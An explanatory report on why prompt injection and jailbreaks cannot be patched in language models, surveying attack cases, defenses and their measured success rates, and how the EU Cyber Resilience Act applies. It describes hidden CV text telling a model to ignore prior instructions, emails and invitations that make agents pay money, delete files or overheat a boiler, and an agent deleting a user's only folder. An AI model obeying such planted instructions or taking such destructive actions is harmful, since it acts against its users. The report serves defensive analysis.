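# What counts as a defect when an AI product's misbehavior cannot be patched

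## What does it mean that an AI product's misbehavior cannot be patched?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on a very large body of writing. This training sets the model's parameters, billions of numbers that it uses to estimate which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. A chatbot is such a model trained further to answer requests. It takes in the conversation so far, produces one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete.

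An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. Ordinary software scans the model's output for commands in an agreed format, such as to send an email, delete a file or set a thermostat, and carries them out. The software then adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an agent that views web pages and clicks and types in the user's browser, so it can do many of the things the user could do there, such as sending money or deleting files in the cloud. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent has usually already acted, for example by sending an email, by the time the user sees the mistake.

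### How programmers fix an ordinary flaw

Suppose a photo app has a flaw that lets an attacker take over a phone when the app opens an image larger than the memory set aside for it. A programmer finds the line that copies the image without checking its size, adds the check, tests the new version and ships it as an update. This update is a patch because it removes the flaw from every phone that installs it, so the attack no longer works with any oversized image. A mitigation only makes a flaw harder to exploit or limits the damage, without removing the flaw.

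SQL injection is a patchable flaw that looks much like the AI problem. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to databases. A careless web shop might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into the "name" field. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can then make the database return every customer's record. The remedy is the parameterized query, in which the shop's program first sends the database a command with a blank in it, then separately sends the visitor's text to fill the blank. The program sets the structure of the command before the input arrives, so the database cannot parse the input as a command, whatever it contains. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this remedy did not require anyone to get better at recognizing malicious input.

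### Why the same fix fails for a language model

Prompt injection means placing text in something a model reads so that the model follows it as an instruction, against the wishes of its user or maker. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then adds the candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application, and the model may well do so.

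In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked Google's Gemini assistants in a similar way, by planting text in emails and calendar invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events, the assistant processed the planted text too, and then opened windows, switched on a boiler or deleted calendar entries. The researchers attacked only their own accounts, and Google added defenses after they contacted it.

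This resembles SQL injection closely enough that many security professionals treat the two as the same thing. David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterized query. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can keep them apart. Inside a language model, he writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". The model receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and performs the same calculation on all of it. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without its privileges can induce to use them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* attributes the difficulty to language itself. SQL's grammar lets a parser tell code from data,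 but English has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Developers tag each stretch of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside tool such as a web search. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering practice but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

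Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what the tags do inside models. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then gave an open model a short conversation about gardening, with the correct tags removed and all of it marked as user text. The classifier still identified the parts written in the style of the model's own reasoning as reasoning, with an average score of 85%, against 2% for user text, so the style of the text outweighed its tag. The same happened when text that sounded like a user's request arrived under the tag for tool output, which is how an injection reaches an agent. Attacks on agents succeeded more often when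 this confusion was stronger.

Ye and colleagues also rewrote one set of attacks to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. This suggests that style is the cause, which the correlation alone would not show. It is also fairly direct evidence that the boundary the tags are meant to draw does not hold inside the models they tested.

There is no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct, because the misbehavior comes from billions of parameters. It is also hard to separate from what customers pay for. For example, a user who asks an agent to "read Anna's email and do what she asks" wants the model to take instructions from an email.

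Developers can train the model further, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. The company trained an automated attacker to find prompt injections that work. One attack it found was an email that caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the model against such attacks and released it to all users. The new version should resist them and probably some similar ones, but it is not guaranteed to resist attacks that the automated attacker never found. OpenAI itself wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". A vendor has little reason to exaggerate the weakness of its own product, so this admission deserves some weight. Half a year later, Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a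 nonprofit that publishes widely used rankings of software security risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

There is also a mathematical argument that training alone can never finish the job. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models that turn trusted instructions and untrusted content into the same kind of internal representation, as current language models do. Imagine a perfect detective who sees one such representation and must say whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the detective's lowest possible error rate is

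P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap at all). With a TV of 0.98 the detective still errs once in a hundred times. For an accidental fault that might be tolerable, but an attacker can go looking for the hundredth case.

The proof then covers safety decisions, such as whether to refuse a request or let a tool run. They need only depend on what the untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. This requirement is weak, since even a model that obeyed a stranger's command in every possible wording would meet it. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside the shared representation can guarantee it, because untrusted text feeds into the same calculation that produces the decision. Training also covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can disguise one request in unlimited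 ways, such as by using look-alike letters or adding a meaningless string at the end.

For single tokens the overlap is certain, because the word "send" has the same representation whoever wrote it. The argument is weaker deeper in the model, where each token's representation also reflects its surroundings and its tags, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption look reasonable for today's models, but they do not show that it must hold for every future one.

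The theorem covers only the model, not designs that enforce a separation by other means, such as a separate program that decides which tool commands may run. If ordinary code caps payments at €50, the cap holds whatever the model outputs. "Cannot be patched" therefore describes the model rather than the whole product, and it may not always be true. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports that small experimental models which receive instructions and user input in separate streams resist injection better, so a boundary may one day form part of the architecture. Pant and colleagues draw a parallel with the buffer overflow, the family of flaws that includes the photo app's, in which data spills over and the computer runs it as code. Individual overflows could always be patched, but the industry needed roughly three decades of changes to processors, operating systems and programming languages to contain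 the family as a whole.

### Three kinds of misbehavior

Prompt injection is one of three ways an AI product can cause harm its maker did not intend. The three ways differ in who supplies the harmful instruction.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize unread mail, and an email from a stranger contains instructions to forward the user's tax documents.

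In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to do what its maker trained it to refuse. In a typical case, someone who wants instructions for making a drug wraps the request in a forged passage of reasoning which concludes that the request is permitted. The user gets what he wanted, and any victim is usually someone else. Researchers often count some jailbreaks as "direct" prompt injection, since the technique can be much the same. This report distinguishes the two because responsibility depends partly on whether the harmful text came from a stranger or from the user.

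The remaining case involves no attacker. A user asks an agent to free some disk space, and the agent deletes the only copy of a folder it has wrongly classed as duplicates. This is a failure of alignment, the work of getting a model to act as its makers and users intend, and a better boundary between instructions and data would not have prevented it. Here too, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the developer has to retrain the model or restrict what it may do, and then test it again.

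A model open to injections or jailbreaks is a *steerable* model: inputs can lead it into harmful behavior its maker did not intend.

### Two bodies of law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), or CRA, sets cybersecurity requirements that companies must meet to sell "products with digital elements", which include both hardware and software. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) mentions baby monitors, smartwatches and apps. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Act and can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a product that breaks the rules. Breaches of the central duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can act before anyone has been harmed, and the fines do not compensate people who are.

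The European Union's Product Liability Directive (PLD), *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), entitles a person who suffers damage from a defective product to compensation from its manufacturer, without having to show that the manufacturer was at fault. The PLD expressly counts software as a product. The injured person sues in a national court and has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, although the directive eases that burden in some situations. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and much of it comes from court decisions.

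Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are already exploiting since 11 September 2026. The Act's other main duties apply from 11 December 2027. For products that reached the market before that day, manufacturers have only the reporting duty, unless the products are later substantially modified.

The PLD covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Many summaries still use the original wording, "after 9 December", which left products placed on the market on that day covered by neither directive. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026". A product first sold in 2028 falls under the PLD with either wording.

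### The home assistant

This report uses one invented case throughout. In 2028, company A sells consumers in the EU a home assistant that it built on a language model made by company B. The assistant reads the household's messages, runs the heating, manages the family's files and pays bills.

A stranger sends the household a message with hidden instructions in it, and the assistant follows them. It deletes the family's photos, pays €3,000 out of their account, and overheats the boiler, which starts a fire that does €40,000 of damage to the home.

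## How well do current defenses against prompt injection work?

Companies A and B had several ways to keep the stranger's message from causing a house fire. B could have trained its model to disregard instructions in incoming mail. Either company could have placed a filter between the mailbox and the model. A could also have designed the assistant so that the model could not overheat the boiler even if it followed the stranger's instructions. Developers usually combine these measures. Training and filters make successful attacks rarer. A restrictive design limits the damage from a successful attack and can block some kinds of attack completely, but it also reduces what the product can do.

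Researchers usually measure how well training and filters work by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. The rate means little without the setting, the number of attempts and how much the attacker could learn from failures. In tests that Anthropic published in September 2026, one of its models followed the planted instruction in under 3% of attempts by one attacker and over 90% by another.

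### Training the model to ignore planted instructions

To train a model against injection, a developer gives it many tasks in which a web page or email contains an instruction that the user never gave. The developer rewards the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring the planted instruction. This training requires more attacks than people can write by hand. OpenAI first built an automated attacker for its browser agent, then trained an attacking model called GPT-Red through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against an opponent that also improves.

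How well defenses work depends heavily on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions. Attacks placed in material that an agent was processing, such as emails, web pages or files, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. The related models Terra and Luna did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, not the probability that a customer suffers a breach.

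Part of the gap may come from differences between the tests, but some of it is probably because instructions in emails are harder to handle. Against a direct attack, the model mainly has to put the developer's rules above the user's wishes. When an email contains an instruction, the model has to determine whether the user would want it followed, and sometimes, as with Anna's email, the user would. Training therefore has to teach the model to judge what the user wants, and the model will sometimes get this wrong.

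Progress can also be uneven. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's pre-release tests, the model matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection evaluation. But Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model became more resistant to instructions in web pages and tool results and less resistant to instructions in text that staff paste in themselves. Pasted text is labeled as coming from the user, so the model has less indication that someone else wrote it. A householder who pastes a letter from a supposed energy company into the chat may therefore have less protection than one who has the assistant fetch the letter.

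### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

A filter is a separate program, often a small model, that classifies text or actions as acceptable or suspicious. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two that work in sequence. "Probes" inspect the results that tools return, before the model acts on them, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In a setting called auto mode, another classifier examines the commands the model is about to send and blocks those that look dangerous. An attack has to get past both, so if each missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were independent, one attack in a hundred would get through. Real mistakes probably overlap, because when a planted instruction resembles routine business, both the instruction and the action it causes can look harmless.

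Filters can help a great deal, but some work much better than others. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. Without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. The company's older safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, while its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. For the weaker Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%, so the improved safeguards removed most of the difference between the models. VentureBeat reported that safeguards for the later Opus 4.8 cut the success rate in coding tasks from 7.03% to 2.09%.

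Filters also raise false alarms. A plumber's email saying "please transfer the balance by Friday" contains an instruction about money from someone other than the user, as many attacks do. A filter strict enough to stop the fraud also stops the plumber's email, and loosening it lets both through. Microsoft combines such filters with "spotlighting", which sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the text, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. The model still reads the marked text, however, and Ye and colleagues found that the style of a text can influence a model more than the label on it.

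### What happens when the attacker adapts

A fixed test runs a list of known attacks against a defense, while an adaptive attacker revises the attack after seeing how the defense responds. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes adaptive attacks on twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The original tests had mainly shown that the defenses stopped attacks their designers already knew about.

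In 2026, adaptive attacks still worked better than fixed ones, at least for jailbreaks. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute for industrial AI, made roughly 50,000 attempts on each of several frontier models using fixed disguises such as ciphers and role-play, and at most 0.2% succeeded. Almost all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another model rewrote the prompt after each refusal. These attacks usually worked within one or two rewrites. The institute concluded that even the most thoroughly tested models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure".

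The Fable 5.1 system card of September 2026 describes its prompt injection tests in unusual detail. The security company Gray Swan supplied Shade, an attack program that learns from its attempts, for the coding and computer-use tests. In the computer-use tests, the model operates a screen with mouse and keyboard. For the browser tests, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds.

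| Fable 5.1 test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, without → with injection safeguards | Scenarios broken, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade attacker | 200 | 9.26% → 2.05% | 31 → 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade attacker | 200 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 38 → 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, Shade attacker | 200 | 0.07% → 0.07% | 2 → 2 of 14 |
| Browser, attacks developed on Opus 4.7 | 10 | 2.64% → 0% | 10 → 0 of 110 |

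The two coding rows use the same model and the same 40 scenarios, and differ only in the attacker, which Gray Swan trained for longer and on more varied attacks in the stronger case. The effect on Opus 5 was even larger. Without probes, the attack success rate rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. A buyer who had seen only the first figure would have thought Opus 5 fairly safe for coding. Probes reduced the second figure to 18.21%, but the stronger attacker still broke all 40 scenarios at least once.

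Anthropic regards the stronger test as strongly favoring the attacker, who trains on the test's own scenarios and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target is set up, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. These are fair reasons not to read 56.87% as a forecast, but they apply less to a mass-market product like the home assistant, because an attacker can buy one and practice on it at home.

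Fable 5.1 has filters against misuse for hacking, and when one is triggered, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among them. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This result probably overstates the newer model's resistance, because the requests that didn't trigger a filter may have contained the milder attacks. Even so, the filters against hacking misuse made the product more vulnerable to prompt injection. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

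The zero in the browser row also calls for caution, because nobody had tuned those attacks to Fable 5.1 or to the filters in auto mode. Chance could explain it too. If the true success rate were 0.27%, 1,100 independent attempts would still all fail about one time in twenty.

The best available figures for comparing developers come from a benchmark that grew out of public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI testing institutes, reported on a large competition in which participants tried to inject instructions into AI agents. Gray Swan then selected 1,804 attacks that worked on several models, across 37 scenarios involving harm such as data theft, deletion or unwanted payments. An attacker given 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of succeeding against Fable 5.1 and a 4.8% chance against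 Opus 5. The chance was 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

Anthropic published this comparison of its own products with its rivals', but Gray Swan ran the tests. The attack list is fixed, so a good score shows resistance to attacks that people have already found, and the list becomes outdated as people find new ones. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July 2026, its attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September figure of 4.8% came after Gray Swan's newer competitions had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic had also changed which filters ran during the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

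Models have nevertheless improved. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of the computer-use scenarios against Opus 4.6 without safeguards, and in 57.1% with them. In September, the figure for Fable 5.1 was 14% (2 of 14 scenarios), with or without probes. The attackers may have differed, but a drop this large in seven months is unlikely to be an artifact of the test.

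### What a 1% success rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, so that the outcome of one says nothing about the next. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and at least one succeeds with probability

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and about a 63% chance in a hundred (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A defense that cuts *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over a hundred attempts to about 10%, but a thousand attempts bring it back to about 63%, and sending a thousand emails costs almost nothing.

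The formula can badly overstate the danger because real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's attack success rates for that model: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. From 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% after ten, which is close, but more than 99% after a hundred. The February figures for Opus 4.6 diverge even more from the formula. A single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time, so eight independent attempts should have reached the success rate that actually took 200. The likely reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Attacks succeed almost immediately in some and never in others, so further attempts are mostly made against the hard ones and fail.

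For a product with many users, the average number of successful attacks matters more, and calculating it doesn't require assuming that attacks succeed independently. If an attacker writes to 100,000 households and each message has a 0.1% chance of working, the average is 100 successes. These successes will probably cluster because the households own the same assistant with the same model. A message that works in one home will tend to work in many, while most other messages will work in none. Anthropic describes the bad case as one email that "compromises every agent that summarizes it". The manufacturer may therefore see no incidents for months and then many in one afternoon.

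### Designs that limit what a deceived model can do

System designs start from the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions. The simplest is least privilege, the old security rule that each component gets only the access it needs. If the home assistant can read the photo folder but has no command for deleting files, no message can make it delete the photos. If a thermostat with its own temperature limit controls the boiler, an attacker can't use the assistant to heat the house above that limit. The drawback is that the assistant also can't delete photos when the owner wants it to.

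Least privilege is also coarse. In an example from *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), an agent has permission to send email, and an injected instruction can still make it send private data in a plausible-looking message. The permission applies to sending email in general, regardless of why the agent is sending a message or whose data the message contains.

User confirmation covers some of this gap. Before any payment, the assistant shows the amount and recipient and waits for the owner to approve. This works only if ordinary software takes those details from the actual payment order, because a deceived model might describe the payment misleadingly. The owner also has to read the details, which they probably will if they approve one payment a week, but someone who approves forty small actions a day will soon press "yes" by habit. Confirmation therefore suits rare and serious actions, such as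 large payments and permanent deletions.

The more ambitious approach is to separate trusted from untrusted text outside the model, much like SQL's parameterized queries. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, CaMeL. Suppose the owner of the home assistant says, "Pay the invoice the plumber sent me." CaMeL would handle the request as follows.

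1. A "privileged" model reads the owner's request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the plumber's latest email, extract the amount and the account number, make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program line by line. The emails it fetches never reach the privileged model.
3. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools. It can only fill in the fields that the program asks for, here an amount and an account number.
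4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may receive it. Anything the program computes from a labeled value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool command, the interpreter compares the labels with written security policies. One policy might require the owner's approval for any payment to an account number that came from an email.

Now suppose the email also contains a planted instruction to delete the photos. The quarantined model may be fully deceived, but it has no command for deleting anything. The program has no deletion step, and the only model that could have written one never processed the email, so the attack fails even if nobody recognizes the instruction as malicious.

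Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an agent without the defense completed 84%. That is a modest loss for such a guarantee. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and where data may flow, but not whether the email is true. A fraudulent invoice can still contain the fraudster's account number. The payment step is then a legitimate part of the program, so whether the payment goes through depends on the policy for that step and on whether the owner notices. An attacker can also corrupt a summary. If the owner asks what came in today, the quarantined model may repeat a planted claim that the bank wants a call at a certain number. CaMeL allows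 this because showing the owner a summary breaks no rule.

Somebody has to write policies that fit the household, and the interpreter must also be sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* criticizes the choice of Python because its flexible features make it hard to prove in advance how information will flow through a program. The paper proposes a small dedicated language with bounded loops and simple conditions.

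Some requests do not fit CaMeL's design. "Read Anna's email and do what she asks" cannot be planned until the email is read, and CaMeL keeps the email away from the planner. A manufacturer can refuse such requests, or let the email shape the plan and give up the protection. This is probably the main reason such designs have not replaced training and filters, since much of an agent's appeal is that it can handle tasks the user has not spelled out.

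Like CaMeL, Microsoft's FIDES controls the flow of information and, according to PYMNTS, aims to prevent indirect injection deterministically, using fixed rules rather than a classifier's estimate.

In the invented case, how well a CaMeL-style assistant would have prevented the harm depends largely on what the owner had asked for. If the owner had asked for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant would have had no step for deleting photos, paying money or controlling the boiler, so the message would have caused none of the three harms. If the owner had asked it to pay the bills that came in, whether the €3,000 was paid would have depended on the payment policy, but the photos and the boiler would still have been safe.

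### Whether complete prevention is possible

Theoretical work helps explain why system designs can offer guarantees that training and filters have not. Besides Pant and colleagues' proof about shared representations, two results apply to training and filtering more generally. Each depends on assumptions that a real product may not meet.

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied training that makes a bad behavior rare without removing it. They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part, where the bad part has a small weight α. Each sentence of a prompt is evidence about which part is more likely to be producing the text, and an attacker picks sentences that point to the bad one. In simplified form, after *n* such sentences the odds in favor of the bad part are

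α / (1 − α) × e^(β*n*),

where β measures how strongly each sentence points that way. The exponential eventually overcomes any α above zero. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so training that cuts α from one in a thousand to one in a million merely doubles the number of sentences the attacker needs.

The argument assumes that the bad part keeps some weight, that the attacker can go on finding sentences that favor it, and that the prompt can be long enough. It proves that a harmful prompt exists, but not that anyone could find it in reasonable time. The theorem would not apply to a model from which training had entirely removed the behavior, but no one knows how to check for this in a model with billions of parameters.

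*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about filters. Developers want filters to be much cheaper to run than the model, since they check everything. The paper proves, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no such filter can tell every harmful prompt from a harmless one. An attacker can hide the harmful content so that the model has enough computation to uncover it but the filter does not. A filter as powerful as the model would avoid the problem but roughly double the running cost. The theorem does not show how often real attackers will succeed.

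Like Pant and colleagues' proof, these two results do not cover restrictions that ordinary software enforces. They also do not rule out a model so resistant that attacking it is not worth the effort. Developers' statements differ mostly on how close models are to that level of resistance. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. PYMNTS, in its account of Anthropic's defenses, described a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem".

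When Anthropic released Opus 5, Boris Cherny, who leads work on the company's coding agent, called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He was relying on the evaluations available in July. Less than six weeks later, Anthropic published results showing that the stronger Shade attacker had succeeded against Opus 5 in all 40 coding scenarios.

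## Does the Cyber Resilience Act treat a steerable model as a vulnerable product?

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) probably does treat a steerable model as a vulnerable product if a stranger can steer the model and it comes with something the customer installs. Because the Act regulates products, the answer depends first on whether a model running in a distant data center is part of one, and then on whether steerability is a "vulnerability" as Article 3 defines the word.

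Most of the detail on the Act's scope comes from guidance that the European Commission published in draft in March 2026 and adopted in final form on 27 July. The guidance is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the law firm Orrick's summary of the final version, the Commission may address the overlap with the EU's AI Act in later guidance. For now, AI companies have to reason from examples about other products, such as thermostats and banking apps.

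### When the model is part of the product

Article 3(1) of the Act defines a product with digital elements as a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing solutions". The Act covers such a product if its intended or foreseeable use includes a data connection to a device or network. The home assistant qualifies, and Annex III lists general-purpose virtual assistants for the smart home among the "important" products of class I. The law firm CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product* explains that makers of these products may certify themselves only if they apply a recognized standard, specification or certification scheme.

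Under the Act, software that people only access remotely is not a product. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* cites an example from the final guidance, in which an app installed on a phone is covered but a web application used only through a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of another product. A chatbot can therefore be covered as an app but not as a website, even though both use the same model with the same weaknesses.

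The phone app is usually just an interface to a model that runs in a data center. That remote processing counts as part of the product if it meets three conditions, which SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) sets out from the final guidance. The processing must happen at a distance, the product must be unable to perform one of its functions without it, and the manufacturer must have designed and developed the software or had someone else do so under its responsibility.

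The home assistant cannot read a message without its model, so whether the model is part of the product depends on the last condition. The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) interprets "under its responsibility" narrowly. The supplier must have built the software solely for the manufacturer and to its specifications, so that the manufacturer owns the technology instead of licensing it. The model would be part of company A's product if A had trained it or had commissioned it from company B for itself alone, but not if A rents the general-purpose model that B offers to everyone. A version that B has lightly adapted for A is probably not part of the product either, because the draft also excludes "slightly modified versions" of a standard service.

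Under the Act, A still has to treat a rented model much like a component bought from a supplier. The closest example in the draft is a banking app with a support chat that another firm wrote and runs. The bank has to consider that an attacker might use the chat to deliver malicious content, and it has to respond in its own product, for instance by isolating the chat from the core banking functions. Security engineers give similar advice about prompt injection in language models.

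Company A is the manufacturer because it markets the assistant under its own name. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance confirms this for anyone who builds a new product from bought-in components. CMS reaches the same conclusion in a separate note on AI models, whether the company uses a commercial model over the internet or downloads an open one. Company B becomes a manufacturer only for products it puts on the market itself, such as its own installed app, in which case its remote model counts as part of the app.

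The Act therefore places the duties on A, which can neither inspect nor change the model's parameters. B can retrain the model but has no duties under the Act for the service it rents to A. CMS adds that an update by the provider can alter a product's security assumptions overnight.

Arguing that a model's parameters are not software would not help A, because the Act covers weaknesses in the whole product, and the assistant includes the code that runs or calls the model. A company that sold only parameters could perhaps argue that it was not selling software. The Act defines software as computer code, and the draft describes code as instructions that a processor executes or that a programmer writes for later translation. Parameters are neither, since they are numbers that code reads.

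### What the Act counts as a vulnerability

Article 3 contains three definitions, each narrower than the last:

- A *vulnerability* is "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of the product that a cyber threat can exploit (Article 3(40)).
- An *exploitable vulnerability* is one that an adversary could effectively use under practical operational conditions (Article 3(41)).
- An *actively exploited vulnerability* is one for which reliable evidence shows that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the system owner's permission (Article 3(42)).

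None of these definitions requires that the weakness be fixable, so a manufacturer cannot avoid them by showing that no patch exists. The word "susceptibility" also fits a model that has no faulty line of code but tends to follow instructions from strangers.

The term "cyber threat" comes from the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, where it means any potential circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely impact network and information systems, their users and other persons. The definition is very broad and does not mention malice.

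**Prompt injection.** The stranger's message to the household fits the first definition fairly easily, because the assistant is susceptible to planted instructions and the stranger exploits this. CMS argues that with commercial models the vulnerability typically arises in the integration, not within the model. But the measurements by Ye and colleagues suggest that part of it lies within the model, which confuses the sources of its text. The definition applies either way, because A is responsible for a product that contains both the model and the integration.

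Exploitability depends on practical conditions. The European Commission points out in the draft that some weaknesses can be exploited only in a laboratory or a simulation. A manufacturer could fairly say this of some test results, such as those of the stronger Shade attacker, but not of injection in general, since Nassi and colleagues took control of ordinary Gemini assistants with calendar invitations.

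Their attacks do not count as active exploitation. They attacked only their own accounts, so no system owner had withheld permission and no malicious actor was involved. SCHUTZWERK reports that the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, also does not count a published exploit as active exploitation if nobody has been seen using it. The stranger's message becomes active exploitation as soon as it works in one home and A has reliable evidence of it.

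In a jailbreak, the attacker is the product's own user. That alone does not rule out applying the Act, because security engineers have long counted a device's owner among its possible adversaries. Makers of pay-television boxes, for example, defend them against their own customers. The kind of rule the user evades matters more.

If a teenager persuades the home assistant to pay for a game from a parent's account, the assistant has failed to control access to the account. This is an ordinary security failure, though the means are unusual. If an adult living alone persuades it to explain how to make a drug, the adult has evaded a rule about content, but no data leaks and no system stops working. Google made a similar distinction in the bug bounty it launched for AI products in 2025. It pays outsiders who report attacks that make an assistant take unauthorized actions, such as unlocking a door,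 and directs complaints about what a model writes to a separate feedback channel.

The Act probably covers jailbreaks that defeat an access control but not those that only produce forbidden text, such as the drug recipe, though the wording does not settle the point. The recipe could be included because a cyber threat can be something that harms "other persons". But that reading would make almost any dangerous output a cybersecurity matter, which seems out of place in a law about protecting data and systems.

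The definition of active exploitation, presumably written with intruders in mind, depends on whether the system's owner gave permission. If the model runs on a device in the user's home, the user owns the system and has consented. If it runs in B's data center, B owns the system and its terms probably forbid jailbreaks. The same words typed into the same model could therefore count as active exploitation in the data center but not in the home.

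Unprompted misbehavior, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a folder while freeing disk space, is hard to classify as a vulnerability because a vulnerability must be a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. A "circumstance" or "event" can be a cyber threat, so one could argue that the agent's tendency to misjudge files is the weakness and the user's untidy disk is the circumstance. But an untidy disk does not exploit anything. Even if a court accepted the broad reading, the deletion would not involve an exploitable vulnerability, because the two narrower definitions expressly require an adversary and a malicious actor, respectively.

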